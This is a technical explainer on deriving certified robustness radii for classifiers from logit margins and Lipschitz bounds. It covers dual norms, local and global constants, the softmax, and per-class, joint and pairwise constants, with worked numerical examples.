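# Turning Lipschitz bounds and logit margins into certified robustness radii

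## Classifiers, perturbations and Lipschitz constants

A certified robustness radius is a distance around an input within which a classifier provably keeps the same prediction. The guarantee covers every change to the input below that size, which testing against known attacks cannot do. One of the least compute-intensive ways to get such a radius needs only two numbers. The first is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest, which comes from a single run of the classifier. The second is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. The method works for any classifier that picks its answer by comparing scores, though most of the research concerns neural networks that label images.

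Such a network takes an input x, a list of d numbers. For a grayscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. The network returns C raw scores called logits, f_1(x) to f_C(x), one for each class. The predicted class y is the class with the largest logit. Many networks add a last step, the softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the prediction, which is why Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) leave it out of their robustness calculation in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the largest other logit, so logits of 4, 2.5 and 1 give a margin of 1.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, meaning that two classes tie for the largest logit. An input that crosses this boundary gets a new predicted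 class.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to push an input across the decision boundary, even though a person would see no reason for a different label. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved each pixel value by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, in whichever direction would increase the network's error. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

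Random noise does far less damage than perturbations chosen to cause errors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reduced two classifiers to 0% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with distortions of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but about half of them were still classified correctly. Harmful perturbations are therefore rare among all perturbations of their size and have to be found by searching. A successful search gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. A failed search shows very little, since a better one may succeed. Tsuzuku and colleagues recall that many of the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, were found inadequate soon after the acceptances were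 announced. A certificate is a proof of a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

### Norms and dual norms

"Small" needs a measure, and three are in common use. For a perturbation δ with coordinates δ_1 to δ_d,

- the L1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates,
- the L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary Euclidean length,
- the L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among them.

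The perturbation δ = (3, −4, 12) has an L1 norm of 3 + 4 + 12 = 19, an L2 norm of √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, and an L-infinity norm of 12. The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. According to Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, minimizing the L-infinity norm changes every pixel slightly, minimizing the L1 norm changes only a few pixels, and minimizing the L2 norm falls in between, with changes that are spread out but still localized. The panda perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 0.007 regardless of how many pixels the picture has.

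Each of these norms has a partner, the dual norm, which measures gradients when the original norm measures inputs. The simplest case is a linear score w · x, whose gradient is the vector of weights w. A perturbation δ changes this score by w · δ. El Ghaoui, in *Dual Norm*, defines the dual norm of w as the largest value that w · δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. It follows that

w · δ ≤ ‖w‖_dual × ‖δ‖ for every δ.

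Let w now be the vector (3, −4, 12) from before. With an L-infinity budget of 1, the most damaging choice moves each coordinate by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign, δ = (1, −1, 1), and the score rises by 19, the L1 norm of w. With an L2 budget of 1, the best direction is that of w itself, and the rise is 13, the L2 norm. So L1 is dual to L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. (With an L1 budget the whole unit goes into the last coordinate, for a rise of 12.)

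Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using the L-infinity case. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have average absolute value m, changing every input by ε can change the score by as much as εmn. With 10,000 inputs, an average of 0.05 and a step of 0.01, the score can change by 5, even though no input changes noticeably.

### Lipschitz constants

Real networks are not linear, and their gradients differ from one input to the next. A Lipschitz constant puts a ceiling on all of them together. The name honors Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician who used the condition to settle when a differential equation has exactly one solution. For a function g with a single number as output, K is a Lipschitz constant if

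|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

In other words, the ratio of the change in output to the change in input never exceeds K. Any number larger than a valid K is also valid, and the smallest valid K gives the tightest bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives an example in which an earlier paper put the constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, at 1. That bound is valid but four times looser than necessary, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4.

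As the sigmoid also illustrates, the constant can be defined through the gradient. For a smooth function, the smallest K is the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs. The total change in g from x to x + δ is the average, along the straight line between them, of the gradient's product with δ. By the dual-norm inequality, none of those products exceeds the gradient's dual norm times ‖δ‖. Conversely, at the point where the gradient's dual norm is largest, a very short step in the worst direction brings the ratio of the change in g to the length of the step as close to that value as one likes. The same rule holds for functions with kinks if one takes the gradients wherever they exist, so it covers networks that use the ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A constant is global if it holds for all inputs and local if it holds only inside a stated region.

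A classifier outputs C logits, so one can bound the Lipschitz constant of a single logit, the difference between two logits, or the whole logit vector, and the choice affects the size of the radius. Bounding the whole vector requires an output norm as well as an input norm. The predicted label has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the decision boundary, so a "Lipschitz classifier" means one whose logits are Lipschitz.

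Finding the tightest Lipschitz constant of a deep network is computationally hard, but a looser one is easy to compute. A network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch distances by at most a factor of 6. In the same way, the product of all the layers' constants is a Lipschitz constant of the network.

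A linear layer maps x to Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Subtracting two outputs cancels b and leaves W(x − x′), so the layer's Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm is the most that W can stretch any vector. This is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. The ReLU has constant 1, and so does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image.

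The product can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the rule gives 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The rule multiplies the norms as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the constant can grow exponentially with depth. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight convolutional and fully connected layers of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and found values between 2.75 and 11, whose product is about 790,000. A small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not mean that they exist, as the same paper notes.

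Most current work avoids the problem by using 1-Lipschitz networks, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 (in L2 unless another norm is named). These networks are usually built by composing layers that each have a constant of at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways to build such layers into three families: a training penalty that pushes weight matrices toward orthogonality, a formula that turns freely chosen parameters into a matrix of spectral norm at most 1, and an optimizer that moves only among orthogonal matrices. Orthogonal matrices are popular because they preserve the length of every vector, which helps to keep the product bound close to the network's true constant. The value 1 is a convention, since dividing all logits by the same positive number divides both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by that number and leaves the predictions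 unchanged.

For years, most of these networks had 32 million parameters or fewer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The method doesn't work for standard transformers, the architecture behind language models, because their attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Replacement layers with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

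### Robust, certifiable and correct

A classifier is robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. It is certifiable if some computation on the model can prove this. Brau and colleagues give an example of each property without the other. A network trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance from x to the decision boundary, but if the margins are small, that distance is too small for the proof to be useful.

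The certified radius is the size that such a proof establishes. It is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so an input whose nearest boundary point lies 2 units away may have a certified radius of only 0.5. Deciding in every case whether a ReLU network is robust within a given radius is NP-complete, which makes exact answers impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing instead takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. A Lipschitz certificate holds with certainty and needs only one run of the network, since its radius is the logit margin divided by a Lipschitz bound, with a factor that depends on the kind of bound.

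A certificate shows that the label stays the same throughout the certified neighborhood, not that it is correct. If the label is wrong, it stays wrong throughout that neighborhood. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every input "cat" has an infinite certified radius but is correct only when the input is a cat.

Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least a stated size. If a network labels 80 of 100 test images correctly and 55 of those have a certified radius of 0.5 or more, its certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is 55%. The 20 mislabeled images don't count, whatever their radii. At size zero the measure equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as the stated size grows. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because some of the other 25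 correctly labeled images may be robust at 0.5 even though this hasn't been proved. Running an attack on the same images gives an upper bound.

This approach developed over about five years. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial examples", bounded a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying bounds for its layers. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits them with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. They proposed penalizing large bounds during training but did not turn them into a radius for individual inputs. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko derived a guaranteed radius for each input, using a local Lipschitz constant for the difference between two logits. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones from the layer-wise approach, but they worked them out only for kernel methods, an older family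 of classifiers, and for networks with one hidden layer, because the computation required grows rapidly with depth. Tsuzuku and colleagues returned to global constants in 2018 to handle large networks. They tightened the bounds for individual layers and used the network's Lipschitz bound during training, which added about as much computation per step as one more image in the batch. After training, the constant has to be computed only once, and the radius for each new input can then be calculated from its logits.

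## How a margin and a Lipschitz bound give a certified radius

Suppose a classifier labels the input x as class y. The certificate is based on the differences s_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x) between the logit of y and the logit of each other class j. These differences are all positive at x, and the smallest is the logit margin. As the input changes, the label remains y as long as they all stay positive.

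Let K_yj be a global Lipschitz constant of s_j. For any perturbation δ,

1. |s_j(x + δ) − s_j(x)| ≤ K_yj × ‖δ‖, by the definition of a Lipschitz constant,
2. so s_j(x + δ) ≥ s_j(x) − K_yj × ‖δ‖, because s_j cannot fall by more than it can change,
3. and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < s_j(x) / K_yj.

Within that distance, class j cannot overtake y. The label is safe if no class can overtake it, so the certified radius is the smallest of these ratios:

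r(x) = min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / K_yj.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it for a one-dimensional input. The graph of s_j stays inside a double cone centered at the point (x, s_j(x)), with edges of slope K_yj and −K_yj. The closest point to x where s_j could reach zero is therefore where the lower edge of the cone reaches zero.

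Take the logits 4, 2.5 and 1 again, and suppose that the difference between the first and second has constant 2 and the difference between the first and third has constant 5. The ratios are 1.5/2 = 0.75 and 3/5 = 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6. The class that limits it is the third one, even though the second has the higher logit. With a single constant for all the differences, which here would have to be 5, the formula reduces to the margin divided by that constant, and the radius drops to 1.5/5 = 0.3. (If the only available constants are for single logits or for the whole logit vector, the denominator also picks up a factor such as 2 or √2.)

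Each ratio also gives a guarantee by itself. In the example, no perturbation smaller than 0.75 can change the label to class 2, whatever it does to class 3's logit. Weng and colleagues state this as a separate result for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

Hein and Andriushchenko had proved the same kind of bound a year earlier with a longer proof, applying the dual-norm inequality to the gradient of s_j along the straight line from x to x + δ. Their proof requires logits with continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks don't have. Weng and colleagues needed only the Lipschitz condition and covered ReLU networks by replacing the gradient with one-sided slopes.

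For a ReLU network and the L-infinity norm, a mixed-integer linear program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) can compute the true distance to the decision boundary, but Fazlyab and colleagues consider it to require too much computation for use during training. Once the Lipschitz constants are known, computing the certificate takes only C − 1 divisions beyond running the network.

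### Ties, norms and valid inputs

The inequality in step 3 is strict because at a distance of exactly r(x), the lower bound on one of the differences is zero, so f_y and f_j may tie. The label then depends on how the software breaks ties, whereas the strict version holds under any tie-breaking rule. Hein and Andriushchenko assume that x itself has a single top class; otherwise the margin and the radius are both zero. They count a tie as a successful attack, yet their theorem includes perturbations whose size equals the radius, as does the version by Weng and colleagues. At that size, y still has the largest logit, but another class may match it.

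The three steps work for any norm, as long as K_yj and ‖δ‖ use the same one. For a p-norm on the input, K_yj is the largest value of ‖∇f_y − ∇f_j‖ in the dual q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Suppose a classifier has two linear logits whose gradients differ by (3, −4, 12), the vector from the earlier example, and its margin at x is 6.5. The certified radius is 6.5/13 = 0.5 in L2, 6.5/19 ≈ 0.34 in L-infinity and 6.5/12 ≈ 0.54 in L1. The L-infinity radius is smaller than the L2 radius, but it covers perturbations that move every coordinate by 0.34 at once, an L2 distance of about 0.59.

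Pixel values usually have to lie between 0 and 1, so part of the ball around an image may contain no valid images. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that it is then enough to maximize the gradient norm over the valid part. The proof still works because every point on the line segment between two valid images is also a valid image. Restricting the maximum to this smaller region never increases the constant, so it never reduces the radius.

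### Multiplying the logits by a constant

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves the radius unchanged because it scales every s_j and every K_yj by the same factor. Adding the same function of x to every logit also leaves the radius unchanged because the function cancels in each difference.

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) study diffusion classifiers, which label an image by measuring how well an image generator can reconstruct it under each possible label. They divide the logits by the number of input values times the number of steps in the generating process. This large divisor makes the Lipschitz constant small, but it also shrinks the gaps between the logits by the same factor, so the certified radius doesn't change.

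The same fact means that 1-Lipschitz networks can assign labels in any way that a network with a finite Lipschitz constant can, despite the common complaint that the constraint limits what they can learn. Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing the label it gives any input, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss*. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network reached 99.96% accuracy, which it could only do by memorizing the images. The constraint does reduce margins, because dividing the logits by a large L makes every margin L times smaller.

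A logit margin without a Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough to judge robustness. Brau and colleagues show this with one image from CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. A ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image network, has a margin of 10.2 at this image, but the margin falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. Since its margin can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance, this radius corresponds to a margin of about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

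The 0.07 was found by reaching the decision boundary, so it is an upper bound on the ResNet's true distance to that boundary. The 0.24 is a lower bound on the corresponding distance for the 1-Lipschitz network. Along the path to the boundary, the ResNet's margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance on average. Any valid Lipschitz constant for the margin must be at least that large, so no global certificate for this network could exceed 0.07 at this image.

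Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Most classifiers learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which pushes up the probability of the correct class and therefore the logit margin. Fazlyab and colleagues note that a larger logit margin doesn't necessarily mean a larger distance to the boundary, for example when the logits change rapidly close to it. Doubling all the logits lowers the loss on every correctly classified image without moving any boundary.

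### Logits and softmax probabilities

The same argument works on softmax probabilities, which users of a classifier usually see, because the softmax is also Lipschitz. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that its constant is at most 1/2 in every p-norm with p ≥ 1, although many analyses use 1. Luo and colleagues also prove the value 1/2 for L2. A radius certified from probabilities is valid, but it is never larger than the one from logits, and it is much smaller for confident predictions.

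Two classes are enough to see why. Let s be the difference between their logits, with Lipschitz constant K. The softmax gives the leading class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and the other class the rest, and the gap between the two probabilities is tanh(s/2). The slope of tanh(s/2) is largest at s = 0, where it equals 1/2, so the probability gap has the Lipschitz constant K/2. Dividing the gap by this constant gives the radius

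tanh(s/2) / (K/2) = 2 × tanh(s/2) / K,

compared with s/K from the logits. Since tanh never exceeds 1, the radius from probabilities never exceeds 2/K, however confident the classifier is.

| Logit difference s | Probability gap | Radius from logits | Radius from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 1/K | 0.92/K |
| 3 | 0.905 | 3/K | 1.81/K |
| 6 | 0.995 | 6/K | 1.99/K |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 12/K | 2.00/K |

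At s = 6, the logit difference certifies about three times the distance that the probability gap does. The probability gap is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.005 per unit of s, but its certificate is computed as if the gap fell at the maximum rate of 0.5 along the whole path. The logit difference has no such flat part.

Computing the radius from probabilities also makes it depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing all logits by 10 reduces s from 6 to 0.6 and K to K/10. The radius from logits is still 6/K, but the radius from probabilities rises from 1.99/K to 5.83/K, although the classifier makes the same decisions. It approaches 6/K as the divisor grows. Chen and colleagues' statement that the scale of the logits does not affect certified robustness is therefore true of certificates computed from logits, but not of those computed from probabilities with a worst-case constant.

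This ceiling can be low. The Lipschitz constant of their diffusion classifier's probabilities can't certify a radius above 0.39 on any image, and the average radius they measured was 0.156. The simplest form of randomized smoothing also has a ceiling. It uses the shares of the vote that the top two classes receive over noisy copies of the input. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the certified radius is 1.253 times the difference between these shares, so it can't exceed 1.253 even if the vote is unanimous.

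The usual form of randomized smoothing first passes each share through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. According to Brau and colleagues, the stretched share has the Lipschitz constant 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The difference between two of them then has the constant 2/σ, and the margin formula gives the radius

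(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes. With σ = 1 and shares of 99.9% and 0.1%, the simple form certifies 1.25 and this one 3.09. In two-class softmax, using the logits amounts to the same repair, since s is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and has no upper limit. When Chen and colleagues adapted their classifier to noisy images and used the second formula, it reached a certified robust accuracy of 54.5% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, nearly twice the old ceiling.

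### Local constants and the cap on the radius

A global constant has to cover the steepest place anywhere in the input space, even if that place is far from x. The certificate only needs to know how steep the logit differences are between x and the perturbed input. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore use a local constant. Let K(R) be a Lipschitz constant of the logit difference that holds inside the ball of radius R around x. With two classes, their theorem gives the certified radius

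max over R > 0 of min(R, margin / K(R)).

With more classes, the second term is the smallest of the ratios (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / K_yj(R), as in the global formula.

The formula takes the minimum with R because K(R) is a bound only inside the ball of radius R. Suppose the margin is 1 and falls by 0.1 per unit of distance up to a distance of 1, then by 10 per unit after that. The local constant for R = 1 is 0.1, so without the cap at R the radius would be 1/0.1 = 10. But the margin is 0.9 at the edge of the ball and reaches zero 0.09 further on, so the true distance to the boundary is 1.09 and the uncapped radius is more than nine times too large. With the cap, the radius is 1, which is correct.

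Increasing the ball's radius R raises the cap on the certified radius, but it also raises the local Lipschitz constant. Suppose an input has a margin of 1.2 and the following local constants.

| R | K(R) | 1.2 / K(R) | Radius certified with this R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best choice of R, including values missing from the table, is 0.3, where the cap and the ratio meet. A smaller R caps the radius below 0.3. A larger R has a constant of at least 4, since a ball can't have a smaller constant than another ball inside it, so its ratio is at most 1.2/4 = 0.3. If the global constant is 10, the global certificate is 1.2/10 = 0.12, so the local one is two and a half times as large. In practice one finds the meeting point by binary search, as Hein and Andriushchenko did.

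They compared the two kinds of guarantee on networks with one hidden layer, trained either with one of three methods to limit overfitting or with none. The local guarantee was always larger. The global guarantee averaged between 21% and 69% of the local one on MNIST, depending on how the network was trained, and between 13% and 24% on CIFAR-10.

A local Lipschitz constant depends on x, so it must be recomputed for every input. An earlier bound for kernel methods took so much computation that it was evaluated only for the best setting of each method. More recent algorithms scale better. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes local L2 bounds for deep networks in time that grows linearly with the number of layers. When the network's input stays inside a small ball, each neuron receives a limited range of values, which narrows the possible slopes of its activation function. For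 example, a ReLU that receives only negative values throughout the ball always outputs zero there, so its slope is zero. As the ball shrinks, the bounds approach the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian at x, which is the smallest value any such bound could have. That limit can't be used as a certificate, because the certified radius is capped at the ball's radius R, which shrinks to zero.

Researchers disagree about whether local Lipschitz constants are worth computing. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global constant reflects only the sharp transitions and gives poor guarantees everywhere else. Fazlyab and colleagues accept that local constants are less conservative, but doubt that they improve on other ways of analyzing a network near a given input, which can be more accurate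 with a similar amount of computation. They prefer better global bounds, at least for training.

The argument about sharp transitions applies to a particular set of logits, not to the resulting decisions. Béthune and colleagues prove that nearly every way of dividing inputs into two classes, however intricate, can be written as the sign of a 1-Lipschitz function whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. The result requires each class to be a closed set. For such logits, a global Lipschitz constant can give the exact robustness radius.

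### When the certified radius equals the true distance

Take two classes again and let D be the true distance from x to the decision boundary. Along the straight line to the nearest boundary point, the logit difference s falls from s(x) to zero, so s(x) equals D times the average slope along that line. The certified radius is s(x)/K. Dividing one by the other gives

certified radius / true distance = average slope toward the nearest boundary point / K.

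If s falls at half the maximum rate on average, the certified radius is half the true distance. The two are equal only if s falls at the full rate K along the whole line. Chen and colleagues call this gap the basic limitation of certificates with a constant Lipschitz bound, because these certificates treat every path as if it were as steep as possible throughout.

Linear classifiers meet the condition. If each logit is f_j(x) = w_j · x, the difference s_j has the same gradient, w_y − w_j, at every input. Its Lipschitz constant is the dual norm of that vector, and the certified radius is

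min over j ≠ y of (w_y − w_j) · x / ‖w_y − w_j‖_dual.

Hein and Andriushchenko point out that this radius is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose there are two classes with weight difference w_y − w_j = (3, 4), and the margin at x is 10. The L2 Lipschitz constant of the logit difference is 5, so the certified radius is 10/5 = 2. The perturbation (−1.2, −1.6) has length 2 and changes the logit difference by −3.6 − 6.4 = −10, which makes the two logits equal. If inputs must stay between 0 and 1, this perturbation may not be allowed, in which case the true distance to the decision boundary is larger than 2.

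The other exact case is the signed distance function. For a classifier with labels +1 and −1, its value at x is the distance from x to the nearest input with the other label, multiplied by x's label. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that this function is 1-Lipschitz in L2. If x and x′ have the same label, a path from x to the other class can go through x′ and on to the point nearest x′ in that class. The distance from x is therefore at most the distance from x′ plus ‖x − x′‖, and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. If they have different labels, the function's values have opposite signs, so they differ by the sum of the two distances. The line segment from x to x′ contains a point where the label switches. The distance from x is at most the length of the segment before that point, and the distance from x′ is at most the length after it, so the sum is at most ‖x − x′‖.

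When f is the signed distance to the decision boundary and K = 1, the certificate at x is |f(x)|, which is the true distance by definition. Brau and colleagues call models designed to have this property signed distance classifiers. For such a classifier, the gradient determines the best attack, which Béthune and colleagues write as δ = −f(x)∇f(x), a single step to the nearest point of the boundary. They see this as a possible gain in interpretability rather than a weakness, since the certificate already gives the step's length. They also show that among all 1-Lipschitz classifiers with the lowest possible error rate, the signed distance function of the best decision boundary has the largest certificates.

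Nobody can write down the signed distance function for the best boundary, because that boundary is unknown. For a trained network's boundary, computing the distance is the hard problem that certificates are meant to avoid. A network can therefore only learn an approximation. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on the correct signed distances to a Koch snowflake, a curve with a nearly fractal outline, and the network reproduced even the sharp corners. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) presents a method that doesn't need the correct distances. It trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate the data from artificial points that fill the surrounding space, leaving a narrow gap between the two, with a loss whose ideal solution is the signed distance function.

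A gradient norm of 1 is the usual test for whether a score behaves like a signed distance. If a path starts at x, where the score F is positive, and always follows the direction in which F falls fastest, F drops by 1 per unit traveled and reaches zero after a length of F(x). The boundary is therefore at most F(x) away, and the certificate shows that it is at least that far. The argument fails if the path gets stuck at a kink. For example, the function 1 + |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, but it never drops below 1, so it has no boundary and the certificate gives a finite radius where the true distance is infinite. The result that Brau and colleagues cite therefore requires a smooth score with a gradient norm of 1 in a region containing the boundary, and it guarantees exact distances only near the boundary.

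## Per-class, joint and pairwise constants

The certified radius divides each logit difference by a Lipschitz constant of that difference. In practice, one often has a constant for each logit or a single constant for the whole logit vector instead. Either one gives an upper bound on the constant the formula needs, so the radius stays valid, but its size for the same network can vary greatly depending on which constant is used.

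### Three bounds on a logit difference

Take two classes i and j and a norm for the inputs. The three constants are the smallest numbers for which the following hold for all inputs x and x′:

- per-class: |f_i(x) − f_i(x′)| ≤ K_i × ‖x − x′‖,
- joint: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖, where f is the vector of all C logits and the norm on the left is a stated output norm,
- pairwise: |(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) − (f_i(x′) − f_j(x′))| ≤ K_ij × ‖x − x′‖.

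A classifier with C classes has C per-class constants, one joint constant for each choice of output norm, and C(C − 1)/2 pairwise constants, since K_ij = K_ji. Ten classes give 45 pairwise constants, and a thousand give 499,500. Certifying a single input requires only the C − 1 pairwise constants that involve the predicted class.

To compare them, let a be the change in f_i between x and x′, and b the change in f_j. The difference between the two logits then changes by a − b. Its size is at most |a| + |b|, which is at most (K_i + K_j) × ‖x − x′‖. Therefore

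K_ij ≤ K_i + K_j.

The two sides are equal only if the same movement of the input can make one logit fall at its maximum rate and the other rise at its maximum rate.

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) certify predictions with the sum K_y + K_j. A prediction y is safe against perturbations of size ε if f_y(x) is larger than f_j(x) + (K_y + K_j)ε for every other class j. They call the assumption behind the sum conservative, and in an appendix they replace the sum with the "margin Lipschitz constant", their name for K_ij.

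For the joint constant with L2 outputs, the changes a and b are two coordinates of the change in f, so a² + b² is at most L² × ‖x − x′‖². Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), it follows that (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), and so

K_ij ≤ √2 × L.

If the logit vector moves by a distance of 1, at worst the leading logit falls by about 0.71 and its rival rises by the same amount, which narrows the gap by √2 (about 1.41). If only one of the two moves, the gap narrows by at most 1. The √2 bound gives a radius of margin/(√2 × L), which is Proposition 1 of Tsuzuku and colleagues.

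No single logit can change by more than the whole vector does, so every K_i is at most L. The sum K_i + K_j is therefore at most 2L, which is √2 times the joint bound of √2·L, so switching from separate constants to the joint one can enlarge the radius by a factor of at most √2, or about 1.41. Switching can also shrink the radius by any factor, because L covers all the classes. If f_i and f_j each have a constant of 1 and a third logit has a constant of 100, L is at least 100, while K_i + K_j is 2.

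For 1-Lipschitz networks, the joint constant is usually the better choice. Their construction guarantees L ≤ 1, which by itself implies only that K_i ≤ 1 for each logit. The joint bound is then √2 and the separate bound is 2. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of about 0.34 and a certified radius of 0.24. Separate constants of 1 would have given a radius of only 0.17.

### Where the √2 comes from

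The √2 is a dual norm. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The logit difference f_i − f_j is then (e_i − e_j) · f, and the dual-norm inequality gives

|a − b| ≤ ‖e_i − e_j‖_dual × ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

The vector e_i − e_j has one entry of 1, one entry of −1 and zeros elsewhere. Its norm depends on which norm is used to measure the outputs.

| Output norm | Dual norm | Factor | Bound on K_ij |
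|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L-infinity | 1 | L |
| L2 | L2 | √2 | √2 × L |
| L-infinity | L1 | 2 | 2 × L |

A smaller factor does not mean a larger radius, because L also depends on the output norm. The L1 norm of a vector is never smaller than its L2 norm, which is never smaller than its L-infinity norm, so L falls or stays the same as the factor rises. With L-infinity outputs, L is the largest of the per-class constants K_i. K_i + K_j is therefore never larger than 2 × L, and is the better bound to use when the individual constants are known.

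For a general p-norm on the outputs, the factor is 2^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Brau and colleagues state it in this form, and Luo and colleagues write the equivalent 2^(1 − 1/p). The two forms match the table for p = 1, 2 and infinity. Both reviews use the same p for inputs and outputs, which can mislead because the factor depends only on the output norm. If a constant bounds the L2 change in the logits per unit of L-infinity change in the input, the correct factor is √2, and using 2 because the perturbation is an L-infinity one would make the radius 29% smaller than necessary. With L2 inputs and L-infinity outputs, the factor is 2, and using √2 would be a worse mistake because it would overstate the provable radius by 41%.

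Luo and colleagues also give a shorter argument for the √2, but it does not work as written. They bound the square of the difference's constant by the sum of the two logits' squared constants, citing a rule that applies to two functions stacked into one vector, not to their difference. For example, let f_1(x) = x and f_2(x) = −x, where x is a single number. Each logit has constant 1, so the sum of squares is 2, but the difference 2x has constant 2, whose square is 4. The conclusion K_ij ≤ √2 × L is still correct, and this example meets it with equality, since the joint constant L is √2 and √2 × √2 = 2.

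Dividing the margin by √2 is valid only when the whole vector of logits is 1-Lipschitz. In the same two-logit example, each logit is 1-Lipschitz on its own. At x = 1 the margin is 2 and the decision boundary is at zero, a distance of 1 away. Dividing the margin by K_1 + K_2 = 2 gives exactly 1, but dividing it by √2 gives a radius of 1.41, which certifies inputs on the wrong side of the boundary.

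### How much separate constants lose

For a given pair of classes, bounding the two logits separately shrinks the radius by a factor of (K_i + K_j)/K_ij. Suppose the logits are linear, with f_i(x) = w_i · x + b_i, input distances measured in L2, and weight vectors of length 1. Then K_i = K_j = 1, and K_ij is the length of w_i − w_j. If the angle between the weight vectors is θ, this length is 2 sin(θ/2), so the ratio is 1/sin(θ/2).

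| Angle θ | K_ij | K_i + K_j | Factor lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 20° | 0.35 | 2 | 5.76 |

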